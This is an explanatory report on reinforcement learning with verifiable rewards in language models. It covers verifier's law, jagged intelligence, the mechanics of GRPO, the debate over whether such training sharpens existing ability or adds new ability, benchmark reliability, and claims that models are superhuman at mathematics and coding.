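# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and the gap between checkable and open-ended AI skill

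## What makes a task checkable, and what is open-ended strategic skill?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is a method for training language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts a task, a computer program grades the attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Since late 2024, AI developers have relied heavily on the method, mostly with mathematics problems and programming tasks, and models have improved very quickly at both. It is much less clear how the method affects skill at work that no program can grade, such as deciding what a company should build or which scientific question a researcher should spend the next three years on.

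### Training and rewards

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is off. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the network develops its own internal representations of patterns this way, without anyone writing the rules by hand. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but has no special tendency to answer a question correctly.

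Everything after that is post-training. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who later ran Tesla's self-driving work, lists its stages in the order the industry adopted them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it shifts towards answers that people prefer. RLVR joined these as a major stage in 2025. Karpathy writes that fine-tuning and RLHF are comparatively short, while RLVR keeps improving the model for so long that the labs gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining.

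Both kinds of reinforcement learning depend on a reward, a number that is high for a good attempt and low for a bad one. The training algorithm uses this number only to determine which way to adjust the model's weights. "Reward" is a technical term here, and the model doesn't receive anything.

Nathan Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the two usual sources of the reward. A good explanation of opportunity cost in economics is clear, accurate, complete and helpful. No formula measures those qualities, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on human preferences and use it to score the answers. If the request is instead for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final figure from the response and compare it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A program that checks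 whether an attempt is correct is called a verifier.

A task can be verifiable even if it has many correct solutions. Lambert also gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the submitted code on three unit tests, with expected outputs of 0, 1 and 55, and any program that passes them earns the reward. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term RLVR, recalls that the team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The name they chose covers tasks like the Fibonacci function, where tests can be used to check many different correct solutions.

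### Solving, checking and verifier's law

Verifiers are practical because checking an answer can take far less work than finding one. Solving a Sudoku puzzle takes a person a long time because each digit has to fit several constraints at once, but anyone can check a completed grid in moments. Checking an answer can also take more work than proposing one. Someone could suggest in seconds that everyone should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet benefits a general population would take years.

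Both examples come from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei that has given the field much of its vocabulary on this subject. Wei's "law" is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He defines verifiability by five properties, which the table applies to four tasks. The scores for the business plan and the research problem are judgements, and some are debatable.

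| Property | Function with unit tests | Competition problem with a numerical answer | Business plan | Choice of a research problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, so far as the tests capture the request | Yes | Partly: people disagree beforehand, and profit settles some of it afterwards | No: experts can disagree even decades later |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Yes | No: years | No: years or decades |
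| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | No: each trial needs a real company | No: each trial needs a real research programme |
| Low noise: the check tracks the quality of the solution | Mostly: thin tests let bad code through | Mostly: a lucky guess also scores | Poor: luck, rivals and the economy all affect the result | Poor: a sound choice can fail and a weak one can get lucky |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked by quality | Partly: the share of tests passed | No for one attempt, which is right or wrong | Yes: profit is a number | Weak: citations and prizes are rough proxies |

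The business plan offers a more continuous reward than the competition problem does. Business has a measure of success, but it arrives late, only once per company, and depends on much besides the plan. Choosing a research problem is harder still, because there may be no agreed measure even at the end. Open-ended work therefore includes both tasks with no agreed test of success and tasks whose success shows only after a long time, and the two may well need different remedies.

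Wei thinks the five properties matter because they allow more learning. When they hold, training can take many steps, and each step carries a lot of information. A verifier that needs one second per attempt can grade 86,400 attempts a day on a single machine, and a developer can run thousands of machines. A business plan that takes three years to test gives only one result in that time, and nobody can go back and try another plan in the same market.

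Wei points out that most proposed benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This record supports the law's claim that AI can learn to solve checkable tasks, but it is limited evidence about how AI does on other tasks, because few people have built tests for them. Nobody has measured the proportionality either, so the law is best read as a rule of thumb with a plausible mechanism.

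The condition that a task be "possible to solve" also matters more than it seems to. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* uses factoring very large numbers as an example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Splitting a number of about 600 digits into its factors would take an ordinary computer years, while multiplying two candidate factors to test them is easy. Even a perfect verifier is of little use to a learner here, because every attempt scores zero and a near miss scores the same as a wild guess. By contrast, Wei describes a puzzle from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking, in which the goal is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of unit size. Each valid packing has a size, so the program can detect slight improvements and build on them.

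A task's verifiability can also change, because someone can often do work in advance that makes checking easier. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but with a thorough set of tests, checking each new submission takes almost no effort. An answer key does the same for a mathematics competition. Sometimes the preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up the checking of answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer may not be on the list. Much of the disagreement about where AI is heading is about how far this kind of preparation can go.

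### The parts of strategic skill

"Strategy" is a loose word for several skills, and the head of a small laboratory needs all of them. She has to choose a problem herself, and it may turn out to be the wrong one. She plans under uncertainty, buying equipment and hiring people before she knows whether the approach works. She deals with other agents, such as rivals, funders and her own staff, who have their own aims and react to what she does. She learns from experience, and has to draw the right lesson from a few results that would fit several explanations. She also has to recognize that a plan is failing and change course early enough to save something, without dropping a good plan at the first setback.

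None of these abilities is inherently uncheckable, as Go and chess show most clearly. Both games are strategic, since a strong player plans many moves ahead against an opponent who is trying to wreck the plan, and abandons a line of attack when the position turns. They are also perfectly checkable, because the rules determine who has won. Machines are superhuman at both. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players alive, in 2016, and programs have pulled further ahead of humans since.

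Go, like business, delays feedback on individual decisions. A move can't be judged by its result until the game ends, perhaps two hundred moves later. But a whole game takes little time on a computer, costs almost nothing, and can start again from an empty board. A program can therefore play millions of games and work out from the results which early moves tend to lead to wins. Long-range planning can be learned under those conditions, but the laboratory head doesn't have them because she can't replay her career.

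The games are good evidence that machines can plan and compete when the result can be checked, but they don't show whether a machine could decide what is worth doing. In these games, both players see the whole board, each faces one opponent whose aim is known, and the rules set the goal, so players never have to choose which problem to work on.

Work can be hard to check without being strategic. O'Reilly tells of Tim Bray, a software developer who read an AI-generated biography of himself and found some large errors along with many subtle ones that only he would have noticed. Writing a short biography involves no rivals or long-range planning, but the person best able to grade it is its subject, who can't review every draft in a training run.

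The skill in dispute is strategic skill in open-ended settings, where feedback comes late or never. If models are weak there, the cause could be the strategy, the lack of a check, or both. Evidence about board games or biographies bears on only one of these two factors.

### Jagged intelligence

Karpathy calls the resulting uneven profile "jagged intelligence", a term the Indian Express credits him with coining. The newspaper cites his 2024 remark that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and "it's not always obvious which is which". He argued that people's mental abilities, by contrast, are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood. In 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI answered five of the six questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A few months later Anuradha Weeraman,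 a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

Single examples like this date quickly. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry", but developers have since fixed that. The broader pattern has better support. Bengio and colleagues, reviewing evidence published before December 2025, found leading systems strong at generating code and answering expert-level science questions, but weak at counting objects in a picture, spatial reasoning, and recovering from a simple mistake partway through a long job. Some apparent jaggedness also comes from comparing different products. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports Karpathy's observation that people who judge AI by a free voice assistant and people who use the best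 paid coding systems are talking past each other.

*Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) explains this pattern by comparing today's AI with the computers of the 1980s. Karpathy argues that the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job then was whether someone could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For today's AI, he argues, the best predictor is whether the result can be verified, because that determines how much a model can practise. To practise, the model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. He expects rapid progress on tasks that meet these conditions, possibly past the best human experts. He expects creative and strategic tasks to lag, along with tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Improvement on those tasks has to come from imitating people or from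 skills that happen to carry over from the practised tasks, and he describes the prospect of such carry-over as "fingers crossed".

The walk-or-drive question fits this account badly. Everybody agrees on the right answer, and a one-word check would grade it, so the chatbots didn't fail for lack of a possible verifier. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, Karpathy (2026) uses a nearly identical example about a car wash and amends his view to say that jaggedness comes from some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Labs build more training environments for code because code is worth money. He also cites chess, at which language models improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes this to the large amount of chess data OpenAI added to pretraining, while others saw a general rise in ability.

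The amendment matters for forecasts. If models lag at a task because nobody can check it, they will probably keep lagging until someone finds a way to check it or skill transfers from other tasks. If they lag because no lab has worked on the task, they could catch up within a release or two once a lab does. Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests that a panel of language models could judge writing tolerably well. He finds that models still write bloated, clumsy code, guesses that training doesn't adequately reward elegance, and sees no fundamental obstacle to adding such a reward.

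It is hard to measure how far open-ended skill lags behind checkable skill. Benchmarks are verifiable almost by construction, as Karpathy observes, so a lab can train on tasks that closely resemble them, and scores then rise faster than general ability. A test of open-ended skill also needs a grading method, and one that is easy and reliable could soon become a training reward.

The gap is the difference between a model's level at checkable tasks and its level at open-ended strategic work, each compared with skilled humans. The questions are whether RLVR has opened such a gap, with models superhuman at checkable tasks, how much skill carries over from checkable tasks to open-ended work, and whether the gap will persist, widen or close. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, needs both experiments that a program can score and judgements about which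 dangers are real and which lines of work are worth pursuing. A model that is strong only at the scoreable part may speed up the building of more powerful AI more than it helps to make that AI safe. A model that also has strategic skill would be a better research partner but harder to control. How the gap changes therefore affects how much AI can help with alignment research at a risk people can still manage.

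## How does training on verifiable rewards work, and does it add new ability?

RLVR might teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. The difference matters for open-ended work, because a method that only makes existing skill more reliable is unlikely to teach strategy to a model with no strategic skill.

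### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Until 2024, developers used reinforcement learning on language models mainly for RLHF. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, with being the first model to show that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning on a large scale. Models like o1 write out their working, called a chain of thought, before answering.

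The method got its name two months later, when Lambert's team introduced it in *Tulu 3* (2024). The team kept the usual RLHF procedure but replaced the reward model with a verifier. It trained on about 30,000 tasks: school mathematics problems, competition problems, and instructions whose constraints a program can check. The gains were modest. In the version with 8 billion weights, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the school problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the competition problems.

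DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got a far larger effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, with no written solutions to imitate. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a set format. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The model's chains of thought grew from hundreds of words to thousands. It increasingly went back over its own work, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

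R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the main R1 model on thousands of example solutions before the reinforcement learning. It later used reward models for requests that no program can grade.

### The objective and its penalty

Training searches for weights that make a certain quantity as high as possible on average. Let x be a question and y an answer. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model would have given it. The quantity in *Tulu 3* is then

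v(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

averaged over the questions and over the answers that the model in training produces. The first term is the verifier's score, which Lambert's team set at 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the number β sets how much drift costs.

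Suppose an answer is 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and training has made each token 10% more likely. The logarithm of 1.1 is about 0.095, so the log term adds up to about 48. The team used a β of 0.05 for its 8-billion-weight model, which makes the penalty about 2.4. A correct answer still earns 7.6 after the penalty, so this much drift is worthwhile if it makes answers correct. Drift that brings no extra correct answers only lowers the reward.

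A model can get better at what the verifier grades while getting worse at everything else. When Lambert's team lowered β, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model drifted further and its average score across many benchmarks usually fell. Later developers have still weakened the penalty. DeepSeek set β at 0.001 and updated the reference model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move far from its starting point. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) removed the penalty to encourage the model to try solutions it wouldn't usually produce.

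### One step of GRPO

To learn from a reward, an algorithm has to compare it with an expected reward. Lambert's team used an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the model, so training it takes a lot of extra memory and computation. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek researchers proposed group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which avoids the second network by comparing the model's attempts at a question with one another. Their experiments scored the attempts with a reward model, but DeepSeek-R1 later combined GRPO with verifiers. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO the de facto algorithm for RLVR.

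A training step goes as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. R1-Zero made 16 attempts per question.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's "advantage".
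4. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
5. A limit called clipping keeps the change small. With a typical limit of 20%, once a token's probability has risen by a fifth, raising it further brings no more benefit in that step. The updated model then attempts new questions.

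If the model makes eight attempts and two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The table gives the results for other groups of eight.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
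| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to penalize |

An attempt with a rare result gets a large update, which makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

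Step 4 is crude because it gives every token in a correct attempt the same +1.73, even the tokens of a wrong turn that the model later corrected. The method works because it averages over many attempts, so reasoning steps that appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones gradually become more likely. R1-Zero's training run graded about 5.3 million attempts, with 32 questions per training step and 16 attempts per question.

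### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

If a model solves a problem one time in ten, a group of eight attempts contains at least one correct attempt 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, only 0.8% of groups contain a correct attempt, so the model learns nothing from more than 99% of the computation spent on that problem. Raising the group size to 64 increases the share of groups with a correct attempt to only about 6%. Problems that are too easy also waste computation. At a success rate of 99%, all eight attempts are correct in 92% of groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* deals with both cases by keeping only the groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt.

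RLVR therefore needs tasks that the model already solves some of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that, as a result, the problems that most need a new way of reasoning provide no training signal. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* adds that the signal is scarcest in subjects or styles of reasoning that are new to the model.

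One remedy is a curriculum, which orders tasks from easier to harder. If practice on easier, related problems raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 5%, the share of useful groups of eight attempts rises from 0.8% to 34%, and training on the hard problem can begin. This works only if skill carries over from the easier problems to the harder one and someone can supply the steps in between. Mathematics has graded exercises for every level, but nobody has a comparable sequence for choosing research problems. Example solutions can also raise a near-zero success rate, and the examples DeepSeek added for R1 were of this kind.

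Long attempts can help or hurt. A model with room to write can notice that one approach fails and try another, which raises its success rate per attempt. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, about four-fifths of the way through training. But a task with many steps also has more places to go wrong. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the model can't repair its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task in 12% of attempts and a 100-step task in about one attempt in 38,000. Training on long tasks therefore depends heavily on the model's ability to recover from errors.

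### Pass@k, and how the curves can cross

If a model solves a problem only once in a thousand tries, an ordinary test will probably make it look unable to solve that problem. To detect this ability, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over all problems in the test. They usually estimate it from more than k attempts per problem. In the group of eight with two correct, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts, and 15 of those contain no correct attempt, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

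In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt. After RLVR, the model solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 50 | 92% | 60% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 60% |

On a single attempt, the trained model scores almost eleven times as high as the base model. From 18 attempts onwards, the base model is ahead because it has some chance of solving every problem. Training here has made the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find, an effect researchers call sharpening, but the trained model can no longer solve 40 of the problems. This can happen in practice because training on some problems also changes how the model approaches others. The model may stop trying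 an unusual approach that was the only way to reach a rare solution.

If RLVR added new ability, the trained model would stay ahead of the base model even at large k. *DeepSeekMath* reported early signs of sharpening. Reinforcement learning made the majority answer across attempts more accurate but didn't improve pass@k. The paper concluded that training seemed to raise the probability of correct responses the model could already produce.

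### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RLVR-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and problems that included pictures. Most of the models came from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, in sizes up to 32 billion weights. In mathematics, both versions got the same prompt, with no worked examples to help the base model.

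Trained models scored higher at small k, but base models repeatedly overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues also followed a single training run, during which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

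The problems that a trained model solved on the 2024 AIME were almost a subset of those its base model could solve. Trained models vary their answers less, so the team raised their sampling randomness to match the base model's, but this closed only part of the performance gap. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave nearly the same result. With each one, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so RLVR was still far from sharpening a model enough to solve in one attempt what its base could solve in 256.

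Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different result. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested, which shows that pass@k can detect new ability when training adds it.

To argue that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning, Yue and colleagues measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found them quite probable. They did this for only two problems, so this evidence is much narrower than the evidence for the crossing curves.

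Pass@k results are also easy to overinterpret. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof, so "the base model can already do it" is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts. They regard 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, but a 23% chance in 256. A high pass@256 also doesn't help a user who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. A user with a verifier could run the base model many times and pick out a correct answer. Open-ended work has no verifier, so a model that is right half the time on the first attempt is far more useful than one that is right once in 200, even if its training added no new ability as measured by pass@k.

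### The evidence for new ability

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one. A base model's guesses are much better than random, so some of its success when given many attempts may come from bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) base their reply on this point. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RLVR-trained version of it at up to 1,024 attempts. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again overtook the trained one as k grew. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every k on the 2024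 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is more convincing because that contest took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorized it.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common, even though it rewards only answers. The proof assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose a fifth of the attempts use sound reasoning, which succeeds 90% of the time, and the rest use unsound reasoning, which succeeds 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.439, so sound attempts get an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. The proof covers only questions the model sometimes answers correctly. It therefore explains why reasoning improves on those questions, but doesn't show that the model learns to solve new ones. They also acknowledge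 that the assumption can fail, because a bias from pretraining may lead to the right answer for the wrong reason, and GRPO will then reinforce the bias.

One weak point of the experiment is that a smaller language model judged the chains of thought, because there were too many to read by hand. Wen and colleagues had it check each chain several times and inspected some of the hardest cases themselves. But the judge had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and it may give higher marks to the complete, explicit style that RLVR also encourages. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, where many questions are physics problems.

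Yue and colleagues anticipated the guessing problem and checked some solutions by hand. Of the hardest AIME problems the base model solved, they could judge six, and the model had at least one valid chain of thought for five of them. That counts against the idea that base models merely guess, although six problems is a very small sample. Programming is a better test because a wrong program has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed there too. However, Wen and colleagues cite work by Yang Chen and others in which an RLVR-trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems, so the results conflict even where guessing can't explain them.

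Most of these training runs were short, which may explain some of the conflict. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues tested a longer schedule in a project called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe as long training with a KL penalty and periodic resets. Liu and colleagues reported solutions that sampling from the base model didn't reach, with the largest gains on tasks where the base model had been weak. This would be expected if new ability takes time to build up, with each newly reliable skill bringing slightly harder problems within range. But the model had only 1.5 billion weights, and according to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

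Tu and colleagues cite a finding by Andre He and others that the GRPO algorithm tends to reinforce solutions that were already likely. When Andre He's team gave extra reward to correct but unlikely solutions and trained for longer, the model proved more theorems when allowed many attempts. So part of the sharpening seems to come from how developers have used verifiable rewards, which they can change.

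### Planning and execution

A single accuracy score doesn't show which part of problem solving has improved. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) divided problem solving into planning (choosing the steps), executing (carrying them out correctly) and verifying (finding and fixing mistakes), and measured the first two. They trained three small Qwen models with GRPO on competition mathematics and sampled 64 solutions per problem. Another language model judged whether each solution contained the necessary steps and whether it carried them out without error.

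Training mostly made the models better at carrying out their plans. Even the smallest model, with half a billion weights, had a valid plan for most problems but often made mistakes in following it. In one case, a model's chance of reaching the right answer depended heavily on whether it had written "unit" or "block", which made no difference to the mathematics. GRPO made the models less sensitive to such arbitrary choices. It substantially reduced elementary errors and lapses of logic, but did little to reduce mistakes in high-school mathematics.

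Training helped mainly on problems of medium difficulty. Solve rates rose most, by 45 points, on training problems that a model had previously solved about 40% of the time. Training made only two previously unsolved training problems solvable, and no previously unsolved test problems. Qin and colleagues call this limit a "coverage wall" and attribute it to weak planning.

This result may bear on the gap between checkable and open-ended skill, since planning is the part of mathematics that most resembles strategy, but the resemblance is loose. A plan here is a list of three or four steps for a school problem that usually has one standard approach, whereas the head of a laboratory has to decide which problem to work on. The models also planned well on most problems before training, which left little room to improve. In this study, RLVR fixed the models' most common failure, and a model whose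 main weakness was planning might have gained something else.

Qin and colleagues' results on an artificial task support that reading. They trained a small network to work out a hidden sequence of actions and apply it. At first, GRPO again mainly improved execution. When they removed misleading cues from the data, reduced the number of possible actions, or supplied four times as many training problems, the network began to solve problems it previously couldn't. The task is far simpler than mathematics, but the results show that the limit isn't inherent to reinforcement learning.

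### How much of the reported gain is real?

All these comparisons depend on accurate scores, but Tu and colleagues found that published scores for RLVR models are often hard to compare. Developers use different prompts and sampling settings. Some report the score from a single attempt and others an average over 64, and some give the trained model more attempts than the base model. Tu and colleagues retested several well-known models under one set of rules, averaging scores over 32 attempts at each problem.

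| Model | Test | Reported score | Retested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 (1.5 billion weights) | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 (1.5 billion) | AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| ProRL's model (1.5 billion) | AIME 2024 | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| ProRL's model (1.5 billion) | Minerva | 48.0% | 39.3% |
| ProRL's model (1.5 billion) | AMC 2023, another school contest | 79.3% | 85.7% |
| DAPO-Qwen (32 billion) | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |

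Some scores fell sharply and others rose, so the errors don't all favor the trained models. ProRL's headline AIME result held up fairly well. The table compares two measurements of each trained model and includes no base models, so it shows how unstable the scores are but not what share of the improvement is false. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, and Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and sampling settings alone shift scores by 3 to 5 points. Many claimed improvements are no larger than that, though DeepSeek's 62-point rise is far larger.

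Memorization is a more serious concern in the dispute over new ability. Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems, and asked them to complete and answer it. Qwen2.5-32B got the right answer 60% of the time. It scored only 3.3% on the 2025 AIME, which was too recent to be in its training data. A Llama model from Meta scored 2.8% on MATH-500, so the missing text wasn't easy to guess.

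Yue et al., Wen et al. and Qin et al. all relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models and used MATH-500. If a base model has partly memorized an answer, it will probably produce it at least once in 256 attempts. This raises the base model's score when it is allowed many attempts, which makes RLVR look as if it only sharpens existing ability. Memorized answers can also exaggerate RLVR's gains, because a model may need little training to recall them reliably. Results on recent problems therefore deserve more weight, and they support the case for new ability more than results on the older tests do.

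Tu and colleagues also found that reasoning models answer many questions that ordinary models leave unanswered. On one set of factual questions, DeepSeek's ordinary model left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%). Among Qwen models with 32 billion weights, unanswered questions fell from 2,492 to 63 while accuracy on the shared questions barely changed, so the smaller reasoning model was answering more questions without having gained much factual knowledge. Training models to imitate a reasoning model's solutions had nearly the same effect, so RLVR isn't the only cause.

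### From small open models to frontier ones

Wen and colleagues note that computing costs have kept most of this research to models of up to 32 billion weights. The dispute was still open in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* started from the crossing curves and proposed a curriculum to overcome them.

Some lessons from small models should hold at any size. For example, GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. But which problems produce only failures depends on the model. DeepSeek's pure reinforcement learning worked on a base model with 671 billion weights but did not work well on one with 32 billion. A stronger base model occasionally solves more of the hard problems, so it has more to learn from, and a large model may get well past a limit observed in a small one.

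DeepSeek's result doesn't show whether large models gain new ability. Training raised its model's average score on the AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%. If the base model had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, it would solve about 93% of them within 16 attempts, and sharpening alone could explain the rise. If it solved a few problems reliably and the rest never, the rise would require new ability. The average is consistent with both cases, and telling them apart takes hundreds of attempts per problem from the model both before and after training. Companies that sell access to frontier models rarely let outsiders use the earlier version.

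Frontier training may also differ in kind. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger training runs, better exploration and tasks with many rounds of interaction could overcome the limits they found. Qin and colleagues say that their results from small models don't rule out new behaviour in larger ones.

Even if each RLVR run only made its base model more reliable at problems it could already solve, later models could still learn to solve new ones. Distillation extends what a model can solve, and RLVR produces a large supply of checked solutions. A developer can train the next base model on solutions that the previous model found once in a thousand attempts. Problems that gave the previous model no training signal may then give the next one some, provided that a verifier can recognize a correct solution.

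## Are models now superhuman at mathematics and coding?

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing open problems in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that AI is now superhuman at coding and advanced mathematics, much as ordinary computers have long been superhuman at arithmetic.

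That comparison sets a high standard, because a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than both a typical accountant and the fastest human calculator who ever lived, and it works almost instantly and costs almost nothing to use. In research mathematics and programming, a model can have some of these advantages without the others. It might outdo a typical professional but not the best specialist, or beat the best specialists on a few problems and fail on the rest. A model that is worse than the best people might still work faster or cost less per result.

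### Problems that someone has already solved

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, uses to test models. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems with known answers, so a program can grade a model's attempts. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs. In September 2026 Astra, by then released as GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%. Vellum, an AI software company, reproduces OpenAI's comparison of Astra with two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1 (87.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (73.2%).

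The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Still, the corrections can't plausibly explain a rise of more than 90 points. A bigger worry is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. But five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved across its two runs were among the 20 that Epoch withheld. Astra scored so high that it must have solved nearly all the withheld problems too.

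Written proofs are harder to grade than final answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes First Proof, a project whose ten problems came from mathematicians who had solved them but hadn't published the solutions. In its second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 written proofs from four AI systems without knowing their source. For seven of the ten problems, at least one proof received a passing grade.

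A typical research mathematician would probably struggle with most Tier 4 problems outside her own field. The best models have therefore very likely passed the typical professional on well-defined problems with a known answer. These tests can't show whether the models have passed the best humans, because humans had already solved every problem.

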